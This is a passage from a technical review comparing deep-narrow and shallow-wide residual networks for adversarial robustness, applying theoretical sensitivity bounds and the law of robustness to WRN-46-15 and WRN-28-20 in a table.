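In this picture, depth adds paths to an ensemble and width makes each path more capable. A larger ensemble might be harder to fool if its paths make different mistakes. This is a conjecture, because the paths share blocks and an attack that fools one may fool many others. Researchers could test it by removing single blocks from deep and wide robust networks and measuring how much robust accuracy falls.

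Dherin and Munn show that the growing number of paths can also cause harm, because the sum can become so large that very deep networks fail to train without normalization. Multiplying each block's correction by $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of blocks, prevents this, but $1/\sqrt{n}$ gave better test accuracy in their experiments. Wide ResNets already normalize their signals, so this failure is less likely at 46 or 70 layers.

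Chizat (2025), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, offers another possible reason to prefer depth. He studied networks with $L$ blocks, each with $M$ hidden units, and kept the number of channels passed between blocks fixed. With suitable scaling, the difference between such a network and an infinitely large one after a fixed number of training steps is at most proportional to

$$\frac{1}{L} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{LM}}$$

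In this setting, $LM$ is constant at a fixed parameter count, so making the network deeper and narrower reduces the first term and leaves the second unchanged. However, widening a Wide ResNet also increases the number of channels passed between blocks, which Chizat holds fixed here. A network close to the infinite limit is also not necessarily robust. *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (2026) finds that the order in which width and depth go to infinity makes no difference, but only for linear networks.

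*A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which adding a block reduces the loss on unaltered test data. The new block must offer a direction in which the loss falls, and the gain must exceed the added statistical error from a more flexible network. That added error shrinks as the training set grows.

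If the same held for the loss under attack, extra depth might help more with more data. In the 2020 grid, however, extra layers helped slightly less with the extra images than without them. Even if the theory did apply, it compares a network with a larger version of itself, so it can't show whether using the same number of parameters to add width would help more.

### What the theories imply for the matched pair

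The table applies the sensitivity bounds and the law of robustness to WRN-46-15 and WRN-28-20, using the number of channels as the width. Researchers proved these formulas for other networks, but applying them here shows which shape each one favours.

| Formula | What it bounds | Value for WRN-46-15 relative to WRN-28-20 | Shape it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of blocks, each with a constant of 1.1 | Largest possible sensitivity | 2.4 times | Wider |
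| Wu, Chen and colleagues, $\sqrt{mH}$ | Largest possible gradient | 1.1 times | Wider |
| Zhu and colleagues, He initialization | Largest possible average sensitivity | 1.8 to 1.9 times | Wider |
| Bubeck and Sellke, basic law | Smallest possible Lipschitz constant | Equal | Neither |
| Bubeck and Sellke, with the factor $D$ | Smallest possible Lipschitz constant | 0.8 times | Deeper |

The first three formulas favour WRN-28-20, but WRN-46-15 was more robust in both data settings. These three formulas are therefore poor guides to choosing a shape, though the result doesn't disprove them, since a network can have a higher upper bound and still be less sensitive. Only the last formula matches the measured result, and it relies on the factor that nearly disappears under reasonable assumptions.

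Huang, Lu and colleagues found that robust accuracy falls in very deep, narrow networks, which is also unexplained. The decline could occur because sensitivities multiply across layers, because layers are too narrow to carry enough information, or because blocks learn little when the signal can bypass them. None of the theories predicts where the decline should begin. Experiments could help separate these causes by measuring clean accuracy, stability and gradients in networks of equal size but different shapes, with the penalty weight tuned for each network.
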